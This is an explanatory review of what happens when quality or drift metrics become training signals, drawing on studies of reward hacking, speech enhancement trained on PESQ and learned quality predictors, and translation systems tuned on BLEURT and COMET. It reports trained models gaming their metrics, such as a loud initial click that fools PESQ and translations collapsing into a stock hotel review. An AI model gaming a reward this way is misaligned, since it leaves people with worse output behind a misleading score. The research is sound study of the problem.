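# When a quality or drift metric is used as a training signal: does it remain a good measure?

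## What changes when a measurement becomes a training signal

In machine learning, a metric is a computable number that stands in for something harder to observe, such as how clear a recording sounds to listeners or whether an answer is correct. Developers use metrics to compare finished models. They also use them in training, which adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the score. A metric that closely tracks quality on models that never trained on it may or may not do so on a model that has, so this has to be tested separately.

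A reasonable metric usually stays useful when training optimizes it lightly, although its scores come out too high. Heavier optimization can lead to outputs that score well but are no better than before, or are worse. How soon that happens depends on the metric, how training uses it, and which outputs training can reach. You cannot tell from the score alone whether it has happened, because training raises the score in either case.

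### Terms and the general form

A quality metric is a computable score meant to stand for how good a model's output is. The target quality is what the metric stands for, such as listeners' judgements. A drift metric is a computable score of how far a model has moved from a reference model (a frozen earlier version) or from its own earlier state. Drift metrics are stand-ins too, since developers rarely care about the distance except as a sign that the model may have lost skills or habits by moving too far.

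A training signal is any quantity whose value changes the model's weights. Often the metric is only part of that signal, as a regulariser: a term that developers add to the main training objective to keep some property of the model in bounds. The usual form is

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

where training tries to make the total small. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use this form to cover supervised learning, reinforcement learning and most else in the field. The number λ works as an exchange rate. With λ at 0.1, cutting the penalty by 10 is worth as much as cutting the task loss by 1. Training therefore lowers the penalty by whatever change in the weights costs the task least, and the cheapest change may be one that moves the number and leaves the underlying property where it was.

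Exploitation means a gain in the metric without a matching gain in target quality. The term does not imply that the model intends this. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes on the metric, which depends on the number of training steps, the size of λ or the number of candidates to choose from. A held-out check is a measurement of target quality that did not influence training, the selection of data or the choice of checkpoint (a saved state of the model partway through training). If a team uses a listening test to decide when to stop training, for example, that test is no longer held out.

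### Why an earlier correlation may not carry over

The British economist Charles Goodhart said in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was thinking of central banks. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he recalls that each country tended to target the monetary aggregate that had had the steadiest relation to national income, and that these relations broke down most severely for the chosen targets. He meant the law as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation.

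*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the idea more exactly. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and the paper distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this. Below, the term also covers a relationship that only weakens.

A correlation between a metric and a goal is measured on a particular population of outputs, and optimising the metric changes that population. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones. The goal is a short total commute, and the metric is average speed. When the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When they were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic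 on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. The true score, which counts commute time, was about 25 times worse than under human-like driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so observations of ordinary driving held almost no information about this case.

Drift metrics can go wrong in a similar way. Laidlaw and his co-authors also studied a simulator of diabetes care, in which a controller can give only slightly less insulin at each step than the original controller and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A metric that compares the two controllers' actions shows little drift despite the large change in what happens to the patient.

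The same problem arises with reward models, which are trained on human or machine preferences to score a language model's outputs. Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the preferred answer highest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead, because the benchmark's answers come from other models, whereas during training the reward model scores new answers from the model being trained, which changes as training proceeds.

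In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the improvement from training against it. They trained four small language models, of one to three billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for true quality. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even though they measured accuracy on prompts from the training set. The correlations are rough because they rest on only 13 reward models, and the measure of true quality is another model's score. Still, accuracy alone would have been a weak guide for a developer choosing among these reward models.

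A metric is more reliable when it is used only to pick among outputs than when it is used for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted how well a reward model would choose the best of several candidate answers. In training, it also mattered whether the reward model came from the same lineage as the model being trained. A plausible reason is that picking among candidates stays within what a model already produces, while training does not.

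### Inflation, lost correlation and reversal

Optimising a metric can make it a poor measure in three ways, which do unequal damage. The score may overstate quality (inflation), stop ranking outputs correctly (lost correlation), or keep rising as quality falls (reversal). A developer can still use an inflated score to pick the better of two outputs, whereas a reversed score leads them to pick the worse one.

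Noise alone can cause inflation. Suppose that true quality G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the metric is M = G + error, where the error is independent of G and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this kind for the simplest Goodhart effect. The variance of M is then 1.25, and its correlation with G is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, which most fields would regard as excellent. The best estimate of G from M is M/1.25, or 0.8 M.

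Suppose we draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest M. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected candidate's M averages about 3.6. Its expected quality is 0.8 times that, or about 2.9. The results for other numbers of candidates, calculated the same way, are below.

| Candidates | Winner's metric M | Winner's expected quality G | Overstatement |
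|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

Selection by M works, in that it finds a candidate of quality 2.9 among the 1,000, about nine tenths of the 3.24 that a perfect metric would have found. But the winner's score overstates its quality, and the overstatement grows with selection pressure, because a candidate with a very high M probably has a lucky error as well as real merit. This happens even though no candidate has exploited the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

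The example also shows a mild form of lost correlation. Among the top one percent of candidates by M, the correlation between M and G is only about 0.53, because these candidates differ little in M while their errors still vary. But the example cannot produce reversal, since expected quality keeps rising however many candidates one adds. This result assumes well-behaved errors. In the theorems that Maier and his co-authors review, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very high quality.

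Real training can damage a metric's ability to rank outputs much more than this. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes training on a reward that depended only on surface features of the answers. It also tracked a separate diagnostic score designed to detect over-optimisation of such features. Before training, the diagnostic varied between 0.44 and 0.99 across examples. Afterwards, almost every answer was wrong, and the scores clustered near 0.99, too close together to rank the answers.

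The reward in the same study shows reversal. At three checkpoints within the first 45 of 476 training steps, the average reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell. The set is small, but accuracy eventually dropped on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine.

Laidlaw and his co-authors found reversal in language models with a more ordinary kind of metric. They trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and used a larger, more robust reward model to stand for true quality. Training with no penalty for drift lowered the language model's score on the larger reward model from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train on the larger reward model for comparison, because a language model optimised hard enough against it could exploit it too. The larger reward model was a usable standard partly because they were not training on it.

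Their definition of reward hacking, the common name for exploiting a reward, requires an outcome this severe. The metric must correlate with true reward under some baseline behaviour, and optimising it must leave true reward lower than the baseline's. An inflated score does not qualify if true reward stays level or improves, even by less than the score suggests.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that if training may in principle reach any behaviour, including randomised behaviour, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant, which makes the condition useless in practice. This does not mean that a given training run will lower the true reward, but it rules out a general guarantee, so any assurance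 has to come from limits on what training can reach.

### Routes by which a metric enters training

Those limits depend on how the metric is used in training. The most forceful method is to use it as a loss and differentiate it. The training algorithm then computes how a tiny change to each pixel or audio sample would change the score, and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. This requires a metric with usable gradients, which neural metrics generally have. It can also change outputs in ways that no existing output shows, including ways that people cannot perceive.

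A metric can instead serve as a reward, in which case training uses only its value. The model produces outputs, the metric scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push on an output equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. An absurd output with a very high score therefore gets almost no push as long as the model almost never produces it. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect the result. They also prove that some errors help, because giving a low score to a mediocre but common output can stop training from settling on it.

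This result seems to conflict with the blocked on-ramps, which were also improbable at the outset. The conflict is less severe because the proof guarantees that errors on an output won't matter only if the output's initial probability is below a threshold. That threshold shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee weakens quickly. The proof also applies to a simplified model with a single prompt, and has little bearing on a driving task in which small changes of behaviour add up over many steps.

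A metric used as a penalty is the second term in the total loss, where it competes with the task. Drift metrics usually serve as penalties, as do measures of how simple or sparse a model's internal activity is. A penalty may be differentiable, or it may simply reduce the reward.

A metric can also influence training without appearing in any loss. A developer may use it to filter data, keeping only the training examples that score well, and the model then learns whatever the filter favoured. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of machine translation, classes both this filtering and tuning on the metric as indirect interference, because the metric acts through the weights. It uses the term direct interference for cases where the metric is used to choose among a model's candidate outputs at the moment of use. This choice changes no weights, so the metric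 is not strictly a training signal, but the chosen output's score is inflated just as in the example of the 1,000 candidates. If the chosen outputs later become training data, the metric affects the weights too.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score is an easily overlooked way of optimising for a metric. A team that saves fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has selected among fifty candidates, even if it used the metric for nothing else. This inflates the winning score, though probably by less than choosing among fifty independent models would, because the versions resemble one another. If a developer also uses the metric to filter training data and reward the model, the final score reflects all three rounds of optimisation. Pombal and colleagues point out that evaluating with a second metric may not remove the bias, because metrics trained on similar data can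 share errors.

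## Speech enhancement trained on a speech-quality score

A speech enhancement model receives speech with noise, echo or other damage and estimates the undamaged speech. The target quality is how good the result sounds to people, which listening tests measure directly. Participants often rate each recording from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score. These tests take time and money, so researchers mostly rely on metrics that predict the ratings, and some train their models on those metrics too.

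The best-known metric is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), which the International Telecommunication Union standardised in 2001 for telecommunication systems. It needs a clean reference, a recording of the same speech without the damage. The algorithm aligns the two recordings in level and time, then passes both through an auditory transform, which approximates how hearing represents sound. It aggregates the remaining differences, called disturbances, over frequency and time and maps the total to the 1-to-5 scale. The union replaced PESQ with POLQA in 2011, but enhancement researchers still use PESQ as their standard benchmark, although it was not designed for that purpose.

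PESQ is not differentiable, so it cannot serve directly as a loss. Some researchers use a differentiable version instead, such as the software package torch-pesq, which skips the time alignment and simplifies the level alignment. Others train a second network to imitate PESQ's scores and differentiate that network.

### Training on PESQ alone

*The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) tested PESQ as a loss by training one network architecture of about 30 million parameters with three different losses. The first was the squared error between the output and the clean recording, and the second was the torch-pesq score alone. The third combined torch-pesq with a term that rewarded distortion, to find outputs that score highly on PESQ despite heavy damage. The training data for all three models was VoiceBank-DEMAND, a common dataset of read English speech mixed with noise, and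 the test recordings contained noise types absent from training.

The results for the first two models are below. SI-SDR compares the amount of clean signal in the output with the amount of distortion. ESTOI estimates intelligibility, DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts ratings without a clean reference, and the word errors come from a speech recogniser.

| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | ESTOI | DNSMOS | Word errors |
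|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 0.79 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 0.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 0.84 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The enhanced recordings had a PESQ of 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art, but they scored below the untreated noisy input on POLQA, SI-SDR and DNSMOS. ESTOI rose and the speech recogniser made about as many errors as before, so the words were still mostly intelligible even though the sound quality had got worse.

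Ten audio experts then rated ten test recordings from 0 to 100, hearing each in five versions: the three models' outputs, the clean original and the noisy input. Of the three models, they preferred the one trained on squared error. They rated both models trained on PESQ below the noisy input, and the one trained on PESQ alone came last, probably because of the high-pitched artefacts it added.

The model with the added distortion term failed differently. It put a very loud click at the start of each recording, which made the speech too quiet by comparison to hear. Its word error rate was 60%. Before the listening test, the researchers cut the first half second and the lowest frequencies from all the recordings so that listeners could hear this model's speech. Its ranking above the plain PESQ model therefore applies only to the edited audio.

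### How one loud sample raises the score

The click works by distorting PESQ's level alignment. For this step, PESQ estimates the power of each recording by summing the squares of its samples, and a single huge sample can dominate the sum. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05, on a scale where ordinary samples lie between −1 and 1. The squares add up to 120. If the first sample becomes 666, the sum rises to about 443,700, nearly 3,700 times its original value. PESQ then gets the level of the whole recording wrong and severely underestimates the disturbance.

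PESQ does not count the click itself as a disturbance, though it should be an enormous one, because the click is removed before PESQ compares anything. The later steps cut the recording into short frames and multiply each frame by a Hann window, a curve that starts at zero, rises in the middle and returns to zero. The click is in the very first sample, which the window multiplies by zero.

De Oliveira and colleagues replaced the first sample of each noisy test recording with 666 and changed nothing else. The PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, well above the 2.78 of the model that had removed noise. A score of 3.46 would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024. The trick does not follow the official PESQ guidance, which recommends at least half a second of silence at the start of a recording.

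Training on PESQ alone produced the high-pitched artefacts, and the click appeared only when training also rewarded distortion. But the one-number test shows that the click raises PESQ on its own, so training on PESQ alone could in principle have produced it too. Which weakness training exploits depends partly on the loss weights and the random starting point.

The researchers closed this loophole by replacing the sum of the squares with the 85th percentile of the squares, multiplied by the recording's length. A single outlier hardly moves a percentile, so the click stopped working on torch-pesq, and the repaired version still correlated at 0.973 with real PESQ on the test set. The repair doesn't fix the other weaknesses, including those that cause the high-pitched artefacts.

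The researchers also found such weaknesses without a neural network. They directly adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings to improve the torch-pesq score, taking 25,000 steps on each recording. They held the first and last few hundred samples fixed to prevent the click. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 on average, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and SI-SDR from 8.5 to 0.5 dB. The adjusted recordings contained distortions, and their noise was louder than before.

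The score from torch-pesq, a differentiable copy of PESQ, reached 4.40, while the real PESQ was 3.76. On some recordings the real PESQ began to fall late in the process while torch-pesq kept improving. By then the optimisation was exploiting small differences between the two. When a developer trains on a copy of a metric, the copy can therefore diverge from the metric, and the metric can also diverge from listeners' judgements.

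### PESQ as a small part of the loss

Developers rarely train on PESQ alone. They usually add it to an ordinary loss with a small weight, which might keep the benefit and avoid the artefacts. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does on two existing enhancement systems, asking twelve audio experts to choose the better of two recordings.

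The first system, SB-SGMSE+, uses torch-pesq for its PESQ term. Its PESQ on VoiceBank-DEMAND was 2.91 without the term, 3.56 with a small one and 3.73 with a larger one, while SI-SDR fell from 19.4 to 13.2 and then 7.7 dB. Converting listeners' choices into relative strengths that add up to one gave 0.53 for the version without PESQ, 0.37 for the small term and 0.10 for the larger one. The version without PESQ and the one with the small term were close on recordings like the training data, but listeners preferred the version without PESQ on a harder, unfamiliar dataset.

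POLQA scores would not have predicted this result. POLQA had detected the problem with the model trained only on PESQ, but on both datasets it scored the version with the small PESQ term highest. A plausible reason is that POLQA works similarly to PESQ and misses some of the same flaws, which matters more when the damage is slight.

The second system, SEMamba, is trained using a network that estimates PESQ scores. Adding this PESQ term to its training raised PESQ only from 3.35 to 3.42 on recordings similar to its training data and lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on dissimilar ones, perhaps because the estimating network had been trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND. Listeners again preferred the version trained without the term (p = 0.03).

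The study also explains why routine evaluation can miss the problem. Enhancement papers often report PESQ alongside three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL. Each composite includes PESQ, which accounts for 59% of the variance in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL. A model that exploits PESQ can therefore seem to improve on all four metrics.

### Learned predictors as rewards

Much recent work trains enhancement models on scores from neural networks that predict listeners' ratings from the recording alone, commonly DNSMOS, NISQA or UTMOS. Because these networks need no clean reference, developers can use them on real noisy recordings, but the scores also don't measure whether the output preserves what the speaker said.

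Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, trained a predictor that tracked human ratings better than NISQA did, then used it as the only loss for an enhancement model. The model's outputs scored 0.88, compared with 0.67 for clean speech, but bore no resemblance to the input. When the predictor was only part of the loss, the model still enhanced the speech but added the same speech-like sound near the start of recordings, and the sound grew stronger with the predictor's weight. Close et al. also report that in an earlier competition, CHiME-7, the system trained on DNSMOS had the best DNSMOS score but the lowest listener rating of the systems that reached the listening test.

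Learned predictors have also helped. In *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a model generated 32 candidate outputs for each noisy recording, and UTMOS ranked them. Training then ran for only 400 steps, keeping the original loss and making the four best outputs more probable relative to the four worst. Twenty listeners compared the model's output before and after this training on 30 recordings and preferred the trained version by 378 votes to 222. But similarity to the original speaker's voice fell from 0.691 to 0.667 on the test set without echo, which these recordings came from. The listeners judged naturalness and comfort, so their votes don't show whether that drop matters.

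*Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compared different rewards, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, and had 21 raters compare the results. With a reward that added DNSMOS, UTMOS and word accuracy, the model beat its starting point in 71% of pairings. With DNSMOS alone, it ranked below the starting point, and with UTMOS alone it was about level. The model rewarded only for word accuracy lost to the starting point head to head but ranked above it overall, possibly because each pairing rests on few judgements.

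*FlowSE-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker support for the same remedy. A reward based on DNSMOS alone raised that score from about 3.36 to 3.59, which the researchers considered implausible and attributed to reward hacking. When they added speaker similarity and a measure of preserved content to the reward, all three scores improved, and DNSMOS still reached 3.55. But all three scores were part of the reward and nobody ran a listening test, so it is unclear how much the change reduced reward hacking.

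Predictors also differ in how easily an optimiser can raise their scores. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained small attack models that had access only to a predictor's score and made changes of a fixed size to each recording. An attack counted as successful if it raised the score by more than 0.3 points while at least one other measure got worse. The attacks succeeded on 90% of recordings against NISQA, 14% against DNSMOS and 6% against UTMOS. This ranking agrees with the listening results for DNSMOS and UTMOS as single rewards, but UTMOS can still be exploited. In *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026), an attack that used the predictor's gradients severely degraded clean speech while its UTMOS score stayed high.

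Alavi and Williamson also tried to repair a predictor by training it to give successful attacks lower scores. An enhancement model trained on the original predictor lost 0.23 points on PESQ, used here as a held-out check, while one trained on the repaired predictor lost only 0.03. But SI-SDR fell by about 6 dB in both cases, and the repaired predictor's scores matched human ratings less closely on unfamiliar kinds of speech. Training the predictor on random changes instead of attacks worked just as well. Without a listening test, it is hard to say whether the repair produced better-sounding speech.

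### Several predictors at once, and what listeners miss

Optimising for several quality predictors at once can still raise their scores without improving how speech sounds. *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues, 2026) tests this by directly adjusting finished recordings from seven enhancement systems, using the gradients of four predictors together. All four scores rose for every system, with NISQA gaining between 1.0 and 2.1 points. A fifth predictor, left out of the optimisation, moved by at most 0.03. Eleven listeners heard no improvement, and their ratings changed by about a point or less on a 100-point scale. By comparison, two of the original systems differed by 8.5 points.

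With the gentler setting, the measures that use a clean reference hardly moved either, so training inflated the score rather than reversing its relationship with quality. Combining metrics did help listeners in the study by Berdoz and colleagues, perhaps because they used the scores only as rewards, whereas Ochiai and colleagues used the scores' gradients.

This kind of inflation can affect competition results. The *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a large set of metrics to choose six finalists and then ranked them by listening tests. On the challenge's public test set, the adjustment moved the baseline system from 13th place to 6th, high enough to qualify for the listening tests, without any change to the model. Ochiai and colleagues recommend that organisers keep the ranking predictors secret.

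Listening tests can also miss errors. In the *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one generative system came first on DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and listeners' ratings of English speech. It came last on similarity to the speaker's voice, and a speech recogniser transcribed its output less accurately than the noisy input. Sach, Fu and colleagues found in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) that the system often invented speech sounds. They recommend pairing listeners' ratings with a measure of whether the output's speech sounds match those of the original, because listeners who never hear the original can't tell when fluent speech contains the wrong words.

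## Translation systems tuned and judged by the same metrics

Machine translation metrics are meant to estimate how people who know both languages would rate a translation. They fall into two families.

Lexical metrics compare the wording of the output with a reference, a translation written by a person. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two share, and chrF does the same with sequences of characters. Both give low scores to a good translation that uses different words. Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT takes the output and the reference, and COMET also takes the source text. MetricX estimates an error penalty of up to 25 points, with or without a reference. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, never needs a reference, so developers can use it on text that nobody has translated. On ordinary systems, learned metrics track human ratings better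 than lexical ones do.

Developers also use these metrics to improve their systems. Minimum risk training adjusts a model's weights to raise the expected score of its translations. The model produces several candidates for each source sentence, and training minimises

risk = Σ P(candidate | source) × loss(candidate, reference)

where a high metric score means a low loss. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The expected score is 0.75, so training makes the first candidate less likely and the other two more likely.

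A second use is data filtering, which keeps only the best-scoring translations for training. The third, minimum Bayes risk decoding, is applied when the finished model translates. The model generates perhaps 20 candidates, and the metric scores each one against the others as if they were references. The candidate with the highest average score becomes the output. This changes no weights, but it still optimises the metric.

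### BLEURT's universal translations

Minimum risk training produced an early and extreme failure. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small translation models in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned copies on one metric at a time, using 12 candidates per sentence. For English to German, fine-tuning on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15%, while BLEU fell by 100% and COMET became negative.

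The model had learned to translate unrelated sentences as a garbled German hotel review that praised the location and the helpful staff. One version appeared 689 times and a nearly identical one 386 times, together accounting for over a third of the translations of the 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine.

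This failure probably required two conditions. The training corpus contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce similar sentences even when the source had nothing to do with hotels. BLEURT also scored these sentences highly, perhaps because its own training data came partly from translation corpora with the same imbalance. BLEURT's error did harm only because the model already produced some of these reviews. Whenever one appeared among the candidates, training made the model more likely to produce it again.

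The failure also depended on the language. Training on BLEURT caused no collapse in the three directions into English, where other learned metrics rose too. Training an English-to-German system on COMET raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the drop in BLEU reflects worse translations or just different wording.

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies, and both prevented the collapse. The first mixed the BLEURT objective with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference. Giving BLEURT 40% to 60% of the weight worked best. The second combined BLEURT with another metric, either COMET or BERTScore. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of the translation with those of the reference.

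Yan and colleagues checked for repeated outputs by computing the entropy of the test translations, which is low when the same sentence keeps recurring. It was 6.58 for the model trained on BLEURT alone and 11.55 for the models trained on combined metrics. The second figure is about the maximum for 3,003 sentences (log₂ 3,003), so the repetition had essentially disappeared. But this check cannot detect wrong translations that differ from one another, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing metrics cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

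### Interference from selection and filtering

Most developers would notice if a translator answered everything with a hotel review, but milder distortion is harder to detect. Pombal and colleagues studied it under the name metric interference, which means using the same or related metrics to both tune and evaluate a system. They tested English–German and English–Chinese translation in both directions. For minimum Bayes risk decoding, they drew 20 candidates per source text from Tower-v2-7B, a strong translation model. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, as the baseline.

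The results from English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest, are below. For MetricX, lower is better.

| Output chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

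Choosing outputs by COMET raised their COMET score by more than a point, but both lexical metrics fell by about four points and BLEURT fell slightly. In the other three directions BLEURT rose along with COMET, so a developer who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed. Repeating the experiment with 50 candidates and with a model ten times larger led to similar conclusions. Language models used as judges showed the same pattern. When Prometheus 2, one of these judges, chose the Chinese-to-English outputs, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell.

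A minority of translations caused most of the disagreement between COMET and chrF. When Pombal and colleagues compared the larger Tower model with the smaller one, both under greedy decoding, the two metrics moved in the same direction on more than 70% of translations. When they compared COMET-based selection with greedy decoding, the metrics still agreed on about 63%, but COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. When two ordinary systems differ by that much on COMET, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

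Their central finding is that selection also inflates metrics related to the one used for selection. When translations were selected by BLEURT, the average COMET score hardly changed, but chrF fell by more than four points. COMET was therefore higher than its usual relation to chrF would predict. A general correlation between two metrics does not seem to be enough to cause this. On the same test set, COMET correlated more closely with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), yet selecting by COMET raised CometKiwi and lowered chrF. This is likely because COMET and CometKiwi have similar designs and training data and therefore share errors.

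Another possible explanation is that COMET's scores were accurate and chrF was penalising good paraphrases. To test this, Pombal and colleagues used human ratings from the 2024 competition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. They compared two English-to-Chinese systems, GPT-4 and the larger Tower model with COMET-based selection, against four others that had not used COMET. For the same advantage over those four in human ratings, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did. Tower's developers had also used quality metrics to filter its training data, so selection may not account for the whole gap.

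Filtering usually did less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose model, on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million, either at random or by their scores on one metric. From English to Chinese, each filtered model did best on the metric used to choose its data, but scores on most other metrics improved too. With CometKiwi as the filter, scores on every metric improved in all four translation directions. English-to-Chinese BLEU, for example, rose from 21.7 to 26.2 and chrF from 24.4 to 26.6. These gains are probably real, because BLEU and chrF are lexical metrics and no lexical metric was used to choose the data.

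Filtering with the other two metrics, MetricX and xCOMET (another relative of COMET), sometimes made scores worse. From German to English, each filter did worse than random selection on eight of the nine reported metrics, including the one used to filter. From English to German, filtering with xCOMET lowered chrF from 50.8 to 39.6 and COMET from 69.3 to 65.5, while raising the xCOMET score by about two points.

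### Inflated scores on better translations

Selecting translations by a metric can improve them even if it also inflates their scores. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, generated up to 1,024 candidates per source text and kept the one with the highest CometKiwi score. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments for each model size on a 100-point scale. Choosing from 1,024 candidates rather than taking a single one raised the average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 69.4 to 74.6 for one with 72 billion. The single candidate was a random sample, which is a weaker baseline than greedy decoding, so part of the gain may come from avoiding bad samples.

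BLEU and chrF would have misled a developer here. Annotators rated the smallest model with 1,024 candidates above models two to five times its size with one candidate, but a smaller model never scored higher than a larger one on either metric.

In Icelandic, the learned metrics rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and chrF fell for all but the largest model. The learned metrics were wrong, as Tan and colleagues found that the chosen outputs often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. When lexical and learned metrics diverge, a developer has to read the translations to find out which metrics are right.

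### Correcting the interfering metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates what the interfering metric's score would have been without interference. They took translations from a system that had not used COMET for selection and fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict each translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. For the affected system, they replaced the real COMET score with the predicted one. The method needs no human ratings, but the developer must know which metric interfered.

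MintAdjust was tested on the 2024 WMT data, using pairs of systems that included Tower with COMET-based selection. The test measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is highest when a metric separates two systems with the same statistical confidence as human ratings do. Across all pairs, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. On pairs of strong systems the gap was wider but still small, at 0.6846 against 0.6775. Switching to another metric did not help either, since xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi all scored slightly below COMET on both sets, and chrF scored only 0.60 across all pairs.

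The gain is small partly because the inputs are biased too. COMET-based selection inflates the related learned metrics, and some of that inflation carries over to the prediction. Lexical metrics avoid this problem but carry too little information, and a version of MintAdjust that used only them scored 0.61. The best version, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems, scored 0.87. But Pombal and colleagues found this combination by comparing versions on the same test data, so its advantage may be partly luck. The correction can also remove real gains, because the predicted score leaves out any improvement that only COMET detects.

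A developer can also try to improve the selection itself. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), from the University of Amsterdam's team, describes choosing among candidates by round-robin voting and reports that this correlates much better with human judgements than standard metric-based selection.

### Reinforcement learning on quality scores

Many recent translation systems train on learned metrics through reinforcement learning, which can strengthen errors that selection would only occasionally pick up. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model should translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best, MetricX gave −2.4 to a Korean translation and −3.1 to an English paraphrase. xCOMET gave the Korean text 98 out of 100, so it would not have caught this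 error. Some models trained on such scores learned to repeat the source text in certain language directions.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by giving the minimum score to any output in the wrong language and adding a term for how completely the words of the source and the translation match up, which penalises omissions and additions. With this reward, an eight-billion-parameter model improved its average BLEU from 17.3 to 19.5 over 1,414 language directions. Its average score from a language model judge rose from 57 to 67. Neither measure was part of the reward, so the improvement is probably real, though the repair covers only the errors the researchers had found.

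Tan and colleagues reproduced an existing method that trains Qwen2.5 models on a larger version of CometKiwi, and compared it with choosing the best of eight candidates from the untrained model. The English-to-Chinese results are below. MetricX scores are negative here, and closer to zero is better.

| Model and method | BLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, one sample | 30.4 | −3.50 | 70.9 |
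| 3B, best of eight | 31.7 | −2.84 | 74.7 |
| 3B, trained on CometKiwi | 22.9 | −3.97 | 69.8 |
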